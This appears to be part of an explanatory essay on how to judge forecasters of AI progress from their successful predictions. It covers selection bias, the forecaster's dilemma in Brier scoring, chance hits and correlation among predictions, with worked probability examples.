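Critics of AI forecasts can make the opposite selection, remembering the misses and forgetting the hits. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. His prediction often appears in collections of failed AI forecasts. Other people collect confident statements that computers would never do things they now do routinely. Lists about a single person work in the same way. Anissimov listed seven failures out of Kurzweil's 108 predictions, and a later list covered the misses of the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

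Every item on a list of someone's hits or misses may be accurate, yet a reader can learn little from the list about how often that person is right. Suppose someone has made 100 predictions about AI and 60 have come true. An admirer can publish 20 of the hits, and a critic can publish 20 of the misses. The admirer's list could be the same if only 20 of the 100 had come true, and the critic's could be the same if 80 had.

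Selective blame is particularly unfair to people who state probabilities. If someone gives a 5% chance to each of twenty possible AI breakthroughs, and one of them happens, the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. A critic can still quote the 5% forecast for that breakthrough as proof that the forecaster failed to foresee it. Denrell, a management researcher, says that people who thought Elvis or the Beatles unlikely to succeed were probably being sensible, given what anyone could know at the time. Others went back to their remarks only because Elvis and the Beatles succeeded.

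The consequences can go beyond embarrassment. An earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009. Lerch and colleagues recount that Italy put a group of seismologists on trial for not warning the public, despite protests from many scientists abroad. In 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison each. In 2015 the Supreme Court acquitted the scientists and upheld a reduced sentence of two years for the official. Whatever the defendants did wrong, people rarely notice the many times seismologists give no warning and no earthquake follows.

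### Readers who know that the examples are selected

Readers may already allow for this selectivity. Anyone who opens a post about ten things its author got right about AI can guess that the author selected which predictions to list.

In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) tested whether people make that sort of allowance when they read about company founders. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group saw five "unicorns", start-ups that had been valued at over $1 billion (Facebook, Spotify, Twitter, Uber and WhatsApp), each listed with a founder who had graduated from college. Another group saw the same companies, each listed with a co-founder who had dropped out. The third group saw no examples.

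The researchers warned participants that not everyone believed the claim and that many unicorns had founders of the other kind. Participants also had to confirm that the researchers had picked the examples because the founders were graduates, or because they were dropouts. They then bet on either an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout, whom the researchers would draw from a representative database that left out the examples. They would win $1 if their founder had started a unicorn. The researchers excluded people who failed the comprehension checks, which left 1,317 of the original 1,650.

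Of those who had seen graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those who had seen dropouts. The groups differed by 55 percentage points, although both had seen the same companies and everyone had agreed that the examples were hand-picked. With no examples, 47% bet on the graduate, so the list of graduates had a much larger effect than the list of dropouts.

Many participants also came up with explanations that the researchers had not offered. Some who had seen graduates said that finishing a degree takes persistence, and some who had seen dropouts said that dropouts are more creative. Among participants who gave a causal explanation, 85% of those who had seen graduates favoured the graduate, compared with 38% of those who had seen dropouts.

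The figure of 55 points may overstate how much people's beliefs changed. Participants had to pick one founder or the other, so someone with no opinion might have followed the only hint available. Lifchits and colleagues accept that the forced choice may have inflated the effect. Participants also had little financial incentive to think carefully, since the researchers set each founder's chance of success at 1 in 500, which made the bonus worth a fifth of a cent on average. However, 85% of those who saw graduates and 78% of those who saw dropouts said they were at least "fairly confident", though that label began at only 33 on a scale of 0 to 100.

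The experiment measured only the effect of success stories about founders. A list of a forecaster's hits is a similar kind of success story, so readers probably don't discount it properly. Real lists also tend to include a persuasive narrative and lack the experiment's warnings.

The paper describes a related mistake people can make when they look for what successful people have in common. In its example, four of five chosen successes share a feature, but only 6 of all 17 successes have it, and it is even more common among the failures. Similarly, a writer could pick five people who foresaw the rise of modern AI, notice that four were outsiders to the field, and conclude that outsiders make better predictions. But the others who foresaw it might mostly have been insiders, and most outsiders might have been wrong.

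It is possible to learn something from successes alone, but it takes more information than these stories usually contain. By Bayes' theorem,

P(success | feature) / P(success) = P(feature | success) / P(feature).

If outsiders were 40% of the people who got a question right but only 20% of everyone who made a forecast, they were right at twice the average rate. To work this out, a reader needs a fair sample of the people who were right and the share of outsiders among all forecasters, including those whose predictions are now forgotten.

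### Why a correct extreme call can be a bad sign

Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that a striking hit can count against a forecaster whose number of misses is unknown. They measure a forecaster's ability by average accuracy over many forecasts, and claim that a correct prediction of an extreme event may be a sign of low ability.

Extreme outcomes are rare, so a person who takes all the available information into account will seldom predict one, while a person who overreacts to each new signal will predict them often and therefore be right about more of them. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang warns that we may end up giving forecaster-of-the-year awards to "a procession of cranks".

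A made-up case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose inflation averages 2% a year with a standard deviation of one point, so that it exceeds 4% about once in 44 years. Each year two forecasters see a hint about the coming figure, with a random error that also has a standard deviation of one point. Because the error varies as much as inflation does, the best forecast is halfway between the hint and 2%. When the hint is 5%, the careful forecaster predicts 3.5%, while the other overreacts by taking the hint at face value and predicting 5%.

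The overreactor is the worse forecaster, with a mean squared error of 1.0 against 0.5. But the careful forecaster predicts inflation above 4% only when the hint is above 6%, which happens about once in 430 years, while the overreactor predicts it about once in 13 years. When inflation does exceed 4%, the overreactor has predicted it about 63% of the time and the careful forecaster about 6% of the time. So if the two types are equally common, someone who correctly predicted one such year is about ten times as likely to be an overreactor as a careful forecaster. More than four out of five of the overreactor's predictions of inflation above 4% are wrong, but a reader who hears only about the correct one can't know that.

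*Predicting the Next Big Thing* supports the formal argument with two laboratory experiments and data from the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters. In an interview with the Harvard Business Review, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) says that personality seemed to lead people to make wild predictions in the laboratory. According to the magazine's summary, people who made wild but successful bets were remembered for them, and were on average the worst predictors.

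The survey collected professionals' forecasts of interest rates and inflation. One analyst correctly predicted six unusual outcomes, more than anyone else, but had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5%, compared with an average of 17.4% for the others. In the last period, the most accurate forecaster was Sung Won Sohn, one of the few who expected high inflation. He credited an intuition he had formed after visiting a California jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two periods.

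A post on the markets blog Daily Speculations criticizes the study's data, which run only from mid-2002 to mid-2005, as too short and too old. It also objects to how Denrell and Fang measured success with extreme events. They looked at periods when the outcome was more than 20% above or below the average prediction, and calculated how often each forecaster had also been more than 20% away from the average. This measure had a correlation of 0.53 with a forecaster's average error, and the post argues that such a correlation would arise by chance.

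The complaint about the period is fair. Three years of quarterly forecasts contain few surprises, and the same surprises affect all the forecasters at once, so a handful of unusual quarters could account for much of the result. The threshold for an extreme outcome is also low. When the average forecast for inflation is 2%, an outcome of 2.5% counts as extreme, though it is much less extreme than a financial crisis or an AI breakthrough.

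The complaint about the correlation is weaker. People who often stray from the average will catch more of the unusual outcomes and usually make larger errors, but that is roughly what Denrell and Fang set out to show. The result also wasn't inevitable, because the forecasters who strayed would have made smaller errors if they had known something the others didn't.

There is better reason to doubt the psychological explanation. Denrell says he used the Journal's survey because its forecasters, unlike sports pundits, who need viewers, had no incentive to be optimistic. But the newspaper also reported Sohn's account of his success, and such publicity rewards forecasters for standing out. According to CXO Advisory's summary, a 2007 paper by Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler uses game theory to show that forecasters who want to beat one another will rationally state extreme probabilities,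 even though this makes them less accurate. The analyst with six hits may have been trying to beat his rivals, but that makes little difference to someone deciding whether to trust his next forecast.

Broader data suggest that forecasts tend to be too extreme. Halperin and Mazlish used average survey forecasts of economic conditions in 89 countries, from as early as 1989. At every horizon, they found that unusually high forecasts were too high and unusually low ones too low. Forecasters revised their expectations too little for horizons of a year or less and too much for horizons of two years or more. Many AI forecasts are for more than two years ahead, so the overreaction in Denrell and Fang's argument may be a bigger problem there than in their quarterly data. This is a guess, since expectations about AI may not follow the same pattern as expectations about inflation.

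### Judging only the years with a disaster

Lerch and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming anything about the forecaster's psychology. If people examine forecasts only after an extreme event, then always predicting extreme events becomes a good strategy, and even the best forecaster will look bad. They call this the forecaster's dilemma.

Suppose a disaster happens in 5 years out of 100. One forecaster gives it a 5% chance every year and another gives it 90%. Their Brier scores (lower is better) depend on which years the grader looks at.

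| | Always says 5% | Always says 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Score in a disaster year | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Score in a quiet year | 0.0025 | 0.81 |
| Average over all 100 years | 0.0475 | 0.77 |

Suppose a century has five disaster years, and every year one forecaster puts the chance of disaster at 5% while another puts it at 90%. Over the whole century, the first forecaster is far more accurate. But people remember the disaster years, and in those years the second forecaster looks prescient, even though neither ever distinguished a dangerous year from a safe one.

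A forecaster who always predicts extremes can appear more accurate than a better-informed one when only extreme outcomes are counted. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes and three forecasters. One knew everything that anyone could know in advance, another always forecast the long-run average, and an "extremist" always added two and a half standard deviations to the best possible forecast. Over all the outcomes, their average errors were 0.64, 0.80 and 2.51 respectively. For the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the errors were 1.35, 2.04 and 1.16, so the extremist did best.

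The same reversal appeared with real statistical models of American growth and inflation between 1985 and 2011. The model that was best over the full period did worse than a simple baseline on the most extreme tenth or so of the quarters. On those quarters, all four models also seemed to forecast inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes no sense and is a reason to be wary of scoring forecasts only on extreme quarters.

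A grader who cares most about disasters may still want a score that reflects this. Statisticians call a score proper if, like Brier's, it gives forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. Scoring only the disaster years makes the score improper, because a forecaster who knows the rule should say 100% every year. Giving disaster years extra weight also makes it improper, because it rewards forecasters for exaggerating the risk.

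As a remedy, Lerch and colleagues discuss attaching the weight to the question instead of the outcome. Suppose forecasters predict how much damage floods will do each year. For each possible level of damage, the grader can take the probability the forecaster gave to damage exceeding that level and calculate a Brier score. Scores for high levels get more weight than scores for low ones. Dry years count too, so a forecaster who predicted ruin in a dry year gets a worse score. In the simulation, a weighted rule like this put the extremist back in last place, with a score of 0.575 against 0.018 for the best forecaster.

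In their tests, Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were not consistently better than ordinary ones at distinguishing good forecasts from bad. Weighted scores can also mislead when extreme events are very rare. If nothing in the record reaches the high levels, the best score goes to whoever gave those levels the lowest probability, even if that probability was too low. The same problem would arise in scoring forecasts of an unprecedented AI catastrophe. Until one occurred, the most dismissive forecaster would always have the best score, but that would not show that they had judged the risk correctly.

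"Forecaster's Dilemma: Extreme Events and Forecast Evaluation" recommends considering all the available cases. It adds that cases can safely be selected by forecast, but not by outcome. For example, it is fine to take every occasion when a person predicted a crash and count how many crashes followed. Taking every crash and counting how many the person had predicted produces the dilemma, because someone who always predicts a crash would get a perfect score.

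### People who foresaw something about AI

Suppose a commentator became famous for predicting a crash in AI stocks. If she had predicted one within twelve months every year for six years, and it came in the sixth, she was right once in six attempts. A reader needs to know about the five misses and how often such crashes happen. If they happen about once every six years, her predictions contained no information about timing. She may have had excellent reasons for thinking the companies were overvalued, but her one success doesn't show that she did.

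Breakthroughs tempt people to overreact in the way that Denrell and Fang describe. A researcher who is deeply impressed by every new demonstration will recognise the important one early, but will also be impressed by several that come to nothing. Colleagues who wait for more evidence will seem slow on the one occasion that everybody remembers. To tell whether the researcher is insightful or just excitable, a reader would have to look up how they reacted to the demonstrations that led nowhere, and few people do.

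Warnings of accidents are different because acting on them can be worthwhile even if most are false alarms. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent an accident costing $100 million, it is worth taking whenever the probability of the accident is above 1%. A person whose warnings come true one time in twenty could then be well worth listening to, but she would not be accurate if she said 90% each time. The sensible response would be to take the precaution and treat her 90% as 5%. Making that correction requires a record of her false alarms, even for someone willing to accept them.

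Assigning blame after an accident takes the same care. Suppose an AI company's safety team estimates a 2% risk of a certain failure, and the failure happens. The team may have been careless, or its estimate may have been right and the team unlucky. If it made fifty such estimates, it should have expected about one failure, but ten would be strong evidence that it had underestimated the risks.

### When a striking hit does count

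Denrell goes too far when he says that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all. The strength of his argument depends on how much luck affects results in the field, as he partly concedes when he contrasts share trading with the Olympic 100 metres, where nobody wins by luck. In at least three situations, a correct extreme prediction deserves more credit than he allows.

One sign that a forecaster had better information is a run of hits without a matching run of false alarms. Repeated hits alone aren't enough, since the analyst with the worst record in the Journal's survey had six extreme hits, and Denrell thinks even two bold successes are more likely a fluke. The hits have to be compared with the total number of extreme calls the person made. In the inflation example, about 18% of the overreactor's extreme calls are correct, so the chance that three in a row succeed is about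 1 in 160. Someone who made exactly three such calls and got them all right probably had better information than either forecaster in the example. This assumes that the three events don't share a cause.

A hit also no longer suggests that its author overreacts when the evidence behind it was strong. If the error in the inflation hint had a standard deviation of a quarter of a point instead of a full point, a careful forecaster who saw a hint of 5% would predict about 4.8%, and would make nearly the same extreme calls as the overreactor. Lerch and colleagues likewise found that the dilemma disappears when the signal is strong enough. An employee of an AI company who has watched an unreleased model pass a difficult test has a strong signal about what the public will see in a few months. Her correct prediction doesn't suggest that she is reckless, but it is also weak evidence about her judgement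 on matters where she has no inside information.

The most important exception in arguments about AI is a consensus that keeps erring in the same direction. Denrell and Fang's careful forecaster does well by staying close to what usually happens, which works only if he knows what that is. Suppose average inflation has risen from 2% to 4% and he hasn't noticed, so he still moves each forecast halfway back to 2%. His mean squared error rises to 1.5 while the overreactor's stays at 1.0, so the overreactor now has the better average as well as the striking hits.

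People who expected rapid AI progress often say that their forecasts looked extreme beside a cautious expert consensus, and that progress repeatedly outpaced that consensus. If so, their hits are evidence that they understood the trend better, and it would be wrong to dismiss them as lucky extremists. People who expected disappointment can make the same argument about periods when results fell short of the enthusiasm. Either group could be right about its own period, but a few remembered hits can't settle it, because forecasters who overreact would have some too. Settling it would require checking whether the consensus usually missed in the same direction, and whether the bold forecasters were also more accurate on the ordinary questions that nobody brings up later.

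## How many predictions it takes for a few to come true by chance

Forecasters who overreact get some predictions right, and so will people with no insight into AI if they make enough predictions. Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how many it takes.

### The chance of at least one hit

Call the chance rate *p* and the number of predictions *N*. Suppose that all the predictions have the same chance rate and are independent, so that the success of one makes the others neither more nor less likely. Each prediction fails with probability 1 − *p*. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, and at least one comes true with probability

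1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each bold prediction independently has a 5% chance of coming true, someone who makes 14 of them is more likely than not to get at least one right. A 95% chance of getting at least one right takes 59 predictions, because the chance that all *N* fail is 0.95^*N*, which falls to 0.05 at *N* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4. When each prediction has a small chance *p*, the number needed is about 3/*p*, or about 300 predictions at 1%.

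Getting several hits by chance takes more predictions than getting one. If *N* independent predictions each have probability *p* of coming true, the probability of exactly *k* hits is C(*N*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *k*), where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* predictions succeed. With 124 predictions that each have a 5% chance of coming true, the chance of no hits is 0.2%, of one hit 1.1% and of two hits 3.7%. That leaves a 95% chance of three or more.

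| Predictions, each with a 5% chance rate | At least one hit | At least three hits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 1% |
| 20 | 64% | 8% |
| 59 | 95% | 57% |
| 124 | 99.8% | 95% |

These predictions need not all come from one person. *Lecture 5*, from a statistics course, makes a similar point with birthdays. In a room of 85 people, there is only about a 21% chance that somebody shares a particular person's birthday, but some two people almost certainly share one. Similarly, if 1,000 commentators with no insight each made ten claims about AI, and each claim had a 5% chance of coming true, any particular commentator would have only about a 1% chance of getting three or more right, but on average about a dozen of the thousand would. Three hits should therefore impress a reader who picked the commentator in advance, but much less so a reader who heard of the commentator because of those hits, since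 somebody would probably have had three hits anyway.

### Ten correct stock tips

An old story about a swindler shows how convincing such a record can look to the person who receives it. In the version told in *Stock Scams and Pascal's Triangle*, the swindler starts with about a thousand names, say 1,024. He tells half that a certain stock will rise and the other half that it will fall. Whatever the stock does, 512 people have received a correct tip. He drops the others and sends the 512 a second tip, again split evenly, which leaves 256 people with two correct tips. After ten rounds, one person has received ten correct tips, and the swindler asks that person to pay for the eleventh.

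A guesser has one chance in 1,024 of calling ten rises and falls correctly, so the recipient is right that one person would be very unlikely to do it by guessing. But the swindler was certain to produce one such record, and the recipient never sees the letters that were wrong. The mathematician Ellenberg explains in *Betting On Math* that the trick works by telling people something true that is likely to lead them to a false conclusion.

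The swindler can do even better if he keeps writing to everyone, so that the 1,024 people receive every possible sequence of tips. One person still gets ten correct tips, but another ten get nine, 45 get eight and 120 get seven. In total, 176 people have seen him get at least 70% right.

Real forecasters don't divide up the possible answers between them like this. If 1,024 people each guessed independently, the formula gives a 63% chance that at least one would get all ten right. Journalists and readers would then find the winner themselves, without anyone having to deceive them.

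Ellenberg often heard the story told as true but found no evidence that it ever happened. The closest he found was a 2008 television programme in which the magician Derren Brown sent horse-racing tips to thousands of people, until one of them believed he had a foolproof system. Van Maanen's *Letters from a clairvoyant* traces the plot to a 1954 short story in the Canadian magazine *Maclean's*, which Alfred Hitchcock's television series adapted three years later. In Hitchcock's version, the victim pays for a last tip on the stock market, which also comes true and makes him rich, although the swindler had sent his last 125 customers an arbitrary prediction.

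Ellenberg thinks investment companies do something similar, perhaps without meaning to mislead anyone. They often run many new funds privately, open the ones with high returns to the public and close the rest, sometimes without telling the public that they existed. Once the public can invest, the surviving funds earn about as much as the median fund. This suggests that a fair test of AI forecasters who became known for a correct prediction would count only the predictions they made afterwards. The earlier prediction is part of why they were selected, so it isn't an independent test of their skill.

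### What unseen misses do to a record

The same arithmetic can show how much a couple of hits should raise a reader's opinion of a forecaster. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 400 out of 40,000 forecasters (1%) are skilled and get hard claims right half the time, while the other 39,600 get them right 5% of the time.

If everyone makes two independent predictions, a skilled forecaster has a 0.5² = 25% chance of getting both right, so 100 of the 400 skilled forecasters do. An unskilled forecaster has a 0.05² = 0.25% chance, so 99 of the 39,600 do. Of the 199 people who get both right, 100 are skilled, so two correct predictions raise the probability that someone is skilled from 1% to about 50%.

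Now suppose everyone makes ten predictions. For anyone with at least two hits, admirers show readers two of them and leave out the other eight predictions.

1. A skilled forecaster gets none right with probability 1/1,024 and exactly one right with probability 10/1,024. That leaves a 98.9% chance of at least two hits, so about 396 of the 400 qualify.
2. An unskilled forecaster gets none right with probability 0.95¹⁰ = 59.9% and exactly one right with probability 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ = 31.5%. That leaves an 8.6% chance of at least two hits, so about 3,411 of the 39,600 qualify.
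3. About 396 of these 3,807 people are skilled, or roughly 10%.

In both cases, readers see the same two predictions that did come true. Those two are weaker evidence of forecasting skill when they come from a larger number of predictions.

| Predictions made | Probability of skill, given at least two hits |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 4% |
| 50 | 1.4% |

Two correct predictions out of fifty barely change the probability that a forecaster is skilled from its initial 1%, because most unskilled forecasters would also get at least two right.

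The 10% figure applies when readers know nothing about the other eight predictions. If they looked them up and found eight misses, the probability of skill would fall to 0.6%, lower than before anyone mentioned the two hits, because a skilled forecaster gets about five out of ten right on average and seldom as few as two. If the eight included three more hits, skill would become very likely. A forecaster who is sure of having done well therefore has a good reason to publish all ten predictions.

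Readers who start out thinking that skilled forecasters are more common will be more confident that a particular forecaster is skilled. If 10% of forecasters were skilled instead of 1%, two hits in two tries would raise the probability that a forecaster is skilled to about 92%, and at least two hits in ten would raise it to about 56%. Much of the disagreement about a famous hit may therefore come from different starting beliefs about how common skill is.

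### Vague wording and extra ways to succeed

All these figures depend on the chance rate, which goes up whenever a grader accepts something close to what the forecaster predicted. In the birthday problem, for example, it takes 23 people for the chance that two of them share a birthday to reach one half. If birthdays a day apart also count as a match, 14 people are enough, and the chance among 23 people is 89% (DasGupta, 2005). The statistician David Hand calls this the law of near enough, and writes that a broad enough class of acceptable outcomes can make the probability as large as anyone likes (Hand, 2015).

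An AI forecast benefits in the same way when a grader reads it generously. Suppose a forecaster has a 1% probability of being skilled, and skilled forecasters get half their claims right. If unskilled forecasters get 5% right by chance, two hits in two tries raise the probability of skill to about 50%. If a generous reading raises the chance rate to 20%, the same two hits raise it only to about 6%. The generous reading should help skilled forecasters too, but even if they then get 60% right, the probability rises only to about 8%.

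Some predictions have many endpoints, or outcomes that people would accept as a success. *Statistical Problems in ESP Research* (Diaconis, 1978) describes B.D., a young man whom some researchers believed to have psychic powers. Diaconis, a statistician and professional magician, watched him perform at Harvard in 1972. Onlookers shuffled a red pack and a blue pack of cards and named two cards, the ace of spades and the three of hearts. They turned over the top cards of both packs together until one of the named cards appeared. When the red three of hearts came up, B.D. shouted "Fourteen", and the fourteenth card after that in the blue pack was also the three of hearts.

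A person who names one card and one position in a shuffled pack has one chance in 52 of being right. But B.D. had never said what was supposed to happen, so the audience would also have been amazed if both threes of hearts, both aces of spades, or one of each had turned up at once. The fifteenth card would have done almost as well as the fourteenth, and so would the ace of spades in either place. Even the three of diamonds would have been "close". Diaconis put the total chance of success at more than one in eight. B.D. also ran several such tests at once and, as Diaconis observed, cheated in some, but the trick with the number fourteen could have worked without cheating.

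Suppose a commentator predicts that AI will "shake up education" within five years. Admirers could later point to a wave of cheating, a national ban on chatbots in schools, a fall in university applications or the success of a tutoring program. If ten such outcomes each had an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 40%. A grader can treat this as one prediction with a 40% chance of coming true or as ten predictions with a 5% chance each, but either way, the prediction was much easier to get right than it would seem to someone who hears only about the outcome that happened.

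Reinterpreting a prediction after the result is known adds to the outcomes that can count as a success. In *Improbable probability*, Hand uses a die to illustrate the effect of choosing after the event. He can guarantee that the next throw will be no higher than the last if he counts only throws that follow a six.

Noticing an unexpected pattern in old predictions can still be reasonable. Diaconis describes an experiment in which a man tried to guess the card another person was thinking of and did no better than chance. Years later, the experimenters noticed that he often seemed to name the card two places further down the pack. They reanalysed the old results and collected new ones with this hypothesis fixed in advance. Critics have questioned whether the records were honest, but Diaconis says that almost everyone accepted this way of following up a surprise. Armstrong's suggestion of grading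 Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 again in 2029 follows the same approach.

Memory can make weak hits look stronger together than they did separately. The professors and students who watched B.D. confused the details of one test with those of another. Diaconis calls this the "bundle of sticks" effect, since an explanation that fits one trick seems to fail because it doesn't fit the next. Similarly, when someone objects that one of a forecaster's hits was vague, admirers may point to a precise one. When someone objects that the precise one was easy, they may point to a bold one that came true years late. Judging such a record therefore requires estimating separately how likely each hit was to come true by chance.

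### When ten hits count as one

The formula for the chance of at least one hit assumes that the predictions are independent, and predictions about AI rarely are. Many recent ones depend on whether models keep improving as companies train them with more data and computing power. Someone who expected this in 2020 could have predicted better chatbots, better programming tools, higher exam scores, larger data centres and rising sales of AI chips, all for the same reason.

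Ten independent claims with a chance rate of 5% each have a 40% chance of producing at least one hit and practically no chance of producing ten. If all ten follow from one idea, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one hit and the chance of ten are both 5%. The expected number of hits, *Np*, is 0.5 in both cases. Correlation makes luck less likely to produce one or two hits but far more likely to produce a long list of them.

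The effective number of predictions is the number of independent predictions that would be worth as much as the correlated ones. If *N* results have the same variance σ² and each pair has the same correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]/*N*. The average of *n* independent results has a variance of σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

*n* = *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ].

Ten predictions are worth about 1.8 independent ones if their correlation is 0.5, and about 1.1 if it is 0.9. Adding more predictions of the same kind soon stops helping because *n* cannot exceed 1/ρ, however large *N* gets. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) studied the general problem for estimates with related errors and found that the upper limits on what such sources are worth tend to be "remarkably low". The result also applies to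 agreement between forecasters. Ten people who learned about AI from the same few papers and blogs provide less evidence than ten who reached the same view separately.

Treating correlated guesses as independent can make chance results look impressive. In the Zenith Radio experiment, listeners tried to guess a random sequence of cards and posted their answers. They were right far more often than independent random guessing would predict, and some people took this as evidence of telepathy. But when people are asked to make up a random sequence, many of them favour similar patterns, so a great many listeners are right at once if the true sequence happens to fit a popular pattern. Diaconis considers the result largely a statistical artefact.

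Forecasters can also exploit correlation on purpose. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone in 2023, when the next presidential election looks like a coin toss, forecasting American politics in 2025. The forecaster could pick a winner and answer every question as if that candidate had won. In a simple version, the answers to twenty questions depend entirely on who wins. A gambler who picks a side and gives every answer a probability of 0 or 1 will get either a perfect Brier score of 0 or the worst possible score of 1. An honest forecaster who says 50% every time will score 0.25. The gambler's average score over both outcomes is 0.5, twice as bad as the honest forecaster's, but half the time the gambler finishes first with twenty correct answers that all depend on one correct guess about the election.

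A correct guess about scaling could still show real insight, but it should count as one hit. In the imaginary population of forecasters, one hit on a claim with a chance rate of 5% raises the probability that the forecaster is skilled from 1% to about 9%. Three independent hits, with no misses, would raise it to about 91%. If ten hits all follow from the same idea, the probability is much closer to 9% than to 91%.

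### Whether luck can explain a detailed scenario

A person whose detailed scenario came true can reasonably answer sceptics that it wasn't luck, because the chance of every part of a long scenario coming true by luck is tiny. Luck would be a plausible explanation only if thousands of other people had written such scenarios and been forgotten, but very few people seem to write them.

The best-known case in AI is a future history of 2022 to 2026 by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, which graders have since scored claim by claim. *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)* (kokotajlod, 2021) describes the most realistic course of events he could think of. He said he expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly, and he challenged anyone who later held that against him to produce their own scenario from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate.

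Few people could have met the challenge. He wrote the scenario for a workshop on such "vignettes", and AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), which collected concrete stories about the future of AI, had held only two small workshops by that October. The stories were meant to cover a range of plausible futures, which makes it a little more likely that one would turn out to be nearly right, as with the swindler's letters. Still, a few dozen stories could cover only a small part of what might happen.

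The strength of the reply depends on how the claims in a scenario are related. Suppose a scenario from 2021 makes five claims about 2026: AI models will write working software, pass professional exams and attract hundreds of millions of users, companies will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and a chip maker will become the world's most valuable company. Suppose also that each claim has a 20% probability of coming true by chance, and that ten people with no special insight each write such a scenario, with five different claims.

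If the five claims in a scenario are independent and each has a 20% chance of coming true, the chance that all five do is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. With ten authors who each write one such scenario, the chance that at least one gets all five right is about 0.3%. It would take 2,166 authors to make that more likely than not. Nobody has found anywhere near that many detailed AI scenarios from 2021, so chance is an unlikely explanation for one whose five claims all came true.

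Now suppose that the five claims share a cause. Each author builds the story around one big idea, such as continued scaling, and has a 20% chance of picking an idea that turns out to be right. If it is right, each claim in the story has an 80% chance of coming true, and if it is wrong, each has a 5% chance. The chance rate for a single claim is still 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 20%. But the chance that all five come true is now

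0.2 × 0.8⁵ + 0.8 × 0.05⁵ = 6.6%,

or about 1 in 15, which is some 200 times higher than before.

| | Independent claims | Claims with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One author gets all five right | 0.03% | 6.6% |
| At least one of ten authors gets all five right | 0.3% | 49% |
| One author gets at least four right | 0.7% | 15% |
| At least one of ten authors gets at least four right | 6.5% | 80% |
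| Authors needed to make a full set more likely than not | 2,166 | 11 |

If the claims share a cause, there is about an even chance that at least one of ten authors will produce a perfect scenario by luck, and a very good chance that at least one will produce a scenario with a single mistake. The correlation between any two of the five claims is about 0.56, so together they are equivalent to about one and a half independent claims. A defender who multiplies the separate probabilities makes the error Hand calls the law of the probability lever, in which a poor assumption makes a fairly likely event look almost impossible. Hand also mentions financial crashes that, according to some calculations, should not have happened in 20 billion years.

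The table treats the ten authors as choosing their ideas independently. If they all chose the same idea and made the same five claims, they would succeed or fail together, and the chance that at least one of them got all five right would fall back to 6.6%. Correlation between authors therefore makes it less likely that at least one will succeed by luck, even though correlation between the claims in a scenario makes this more likely. Both kinds of correlation could easily occur in a small community that discusses AI constantly.

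The claims in Kokotajlo's scenario aren't independent, because he wrote each year on the assumption that the earlier years had gone as he described. The probability that two events both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, and this second factor is often much higher than the second event's probability on its own. If each year's events had a 60% chance given the years before, a five-year story would have about an 8% chance of coming true throughout. Sixty percent is probably too generous for a detailed year, but the example shows that the length of a story is a poor guide to how unlikely it is.

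The reply regains much of its strength if the scenario also contains hits that don't follow from the main idea. Suppose the invented scenario also included two independent claims, each with a 20% chance of coming true by luck, such as a particular change in the law and a particular failure of an AI product. The chance of getting everything right would fall from 1 in 15 to about 1 in 380, and the chance that any of ten authors would manage it would fall to under 3%. The two extra hits would be stronger evidence against luck than the original five combined. The best evidence on whether Kokotajlo had unusual foresight therefore comes from details that a person who believed in scaling could easily have got wrong.

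### What is usually missing

To judge whether luck explains a set of correct predictions, a reader needs to know how many predictions were made, how likely each one was to come true by chance, and how strongly they were correlated. People who cite a successful AI forecast rarely provide any of these.

For recent forecasts, the chance rate is sometimes available from a prediction site that had the same question open on the day of the forecast. The site's probability gives a fair idea of how likely informed people thought the event was. Older predictions and vague ones have no such record, so graders have to guess the chance rate when they already know the outcome.

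It may be possible to count one person's predictions if they wrote them all down in public and deleted none. Predictions made in podcasts, talks and private conversations make the count less certain. When a prediction became famous only after it came true, the relevant count includes the predictions of everyone who would have attracted the same attention by being right, and that total is almost never known.

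Even without knowing exactly how many predictions a forecaster made, a reader can estimate how many it would take to produce the known hits by luck. If each prediction has a 5% chance of coming true by luck, three or more hits become more likely than not after 54 independent predictions. Someone who makes one bold prediction about AI a week will reach that number in just over a year, so luck could plausibly explain three hits by a commentator who predicts that often. With a 1% chance, it takes about 270 predictions, and with a 20% chance, it takes 14. If the forecaster made far fewer predictions than luck would require, and others whose hits would have become just as famous did not make many either, the hits deserve some credit.

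Correlation between predictions is the hardest to estimate, because nobody can rerun the years since 2020 to see which predictions fail together. At best, a reader can take the correct predictions in pairs and ask whether someone who knew about the first would still have been surprised by the second.

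## Why forecasts of an arrival date are judged on a biased sample

Forecasts of when AI will match human abilities are strongly correlated because they all concern the same event. Sceptics often say that these forecasts have always failed, so new ones deserve no weight. In a study separate from his work on Kahn and Wiener, Muehlhauser (2016) examined a milder version of this argument, that AI researchers have repeatedly promised too much and are probably doing it again. He read histories of the field and looked up many of the original predictions.

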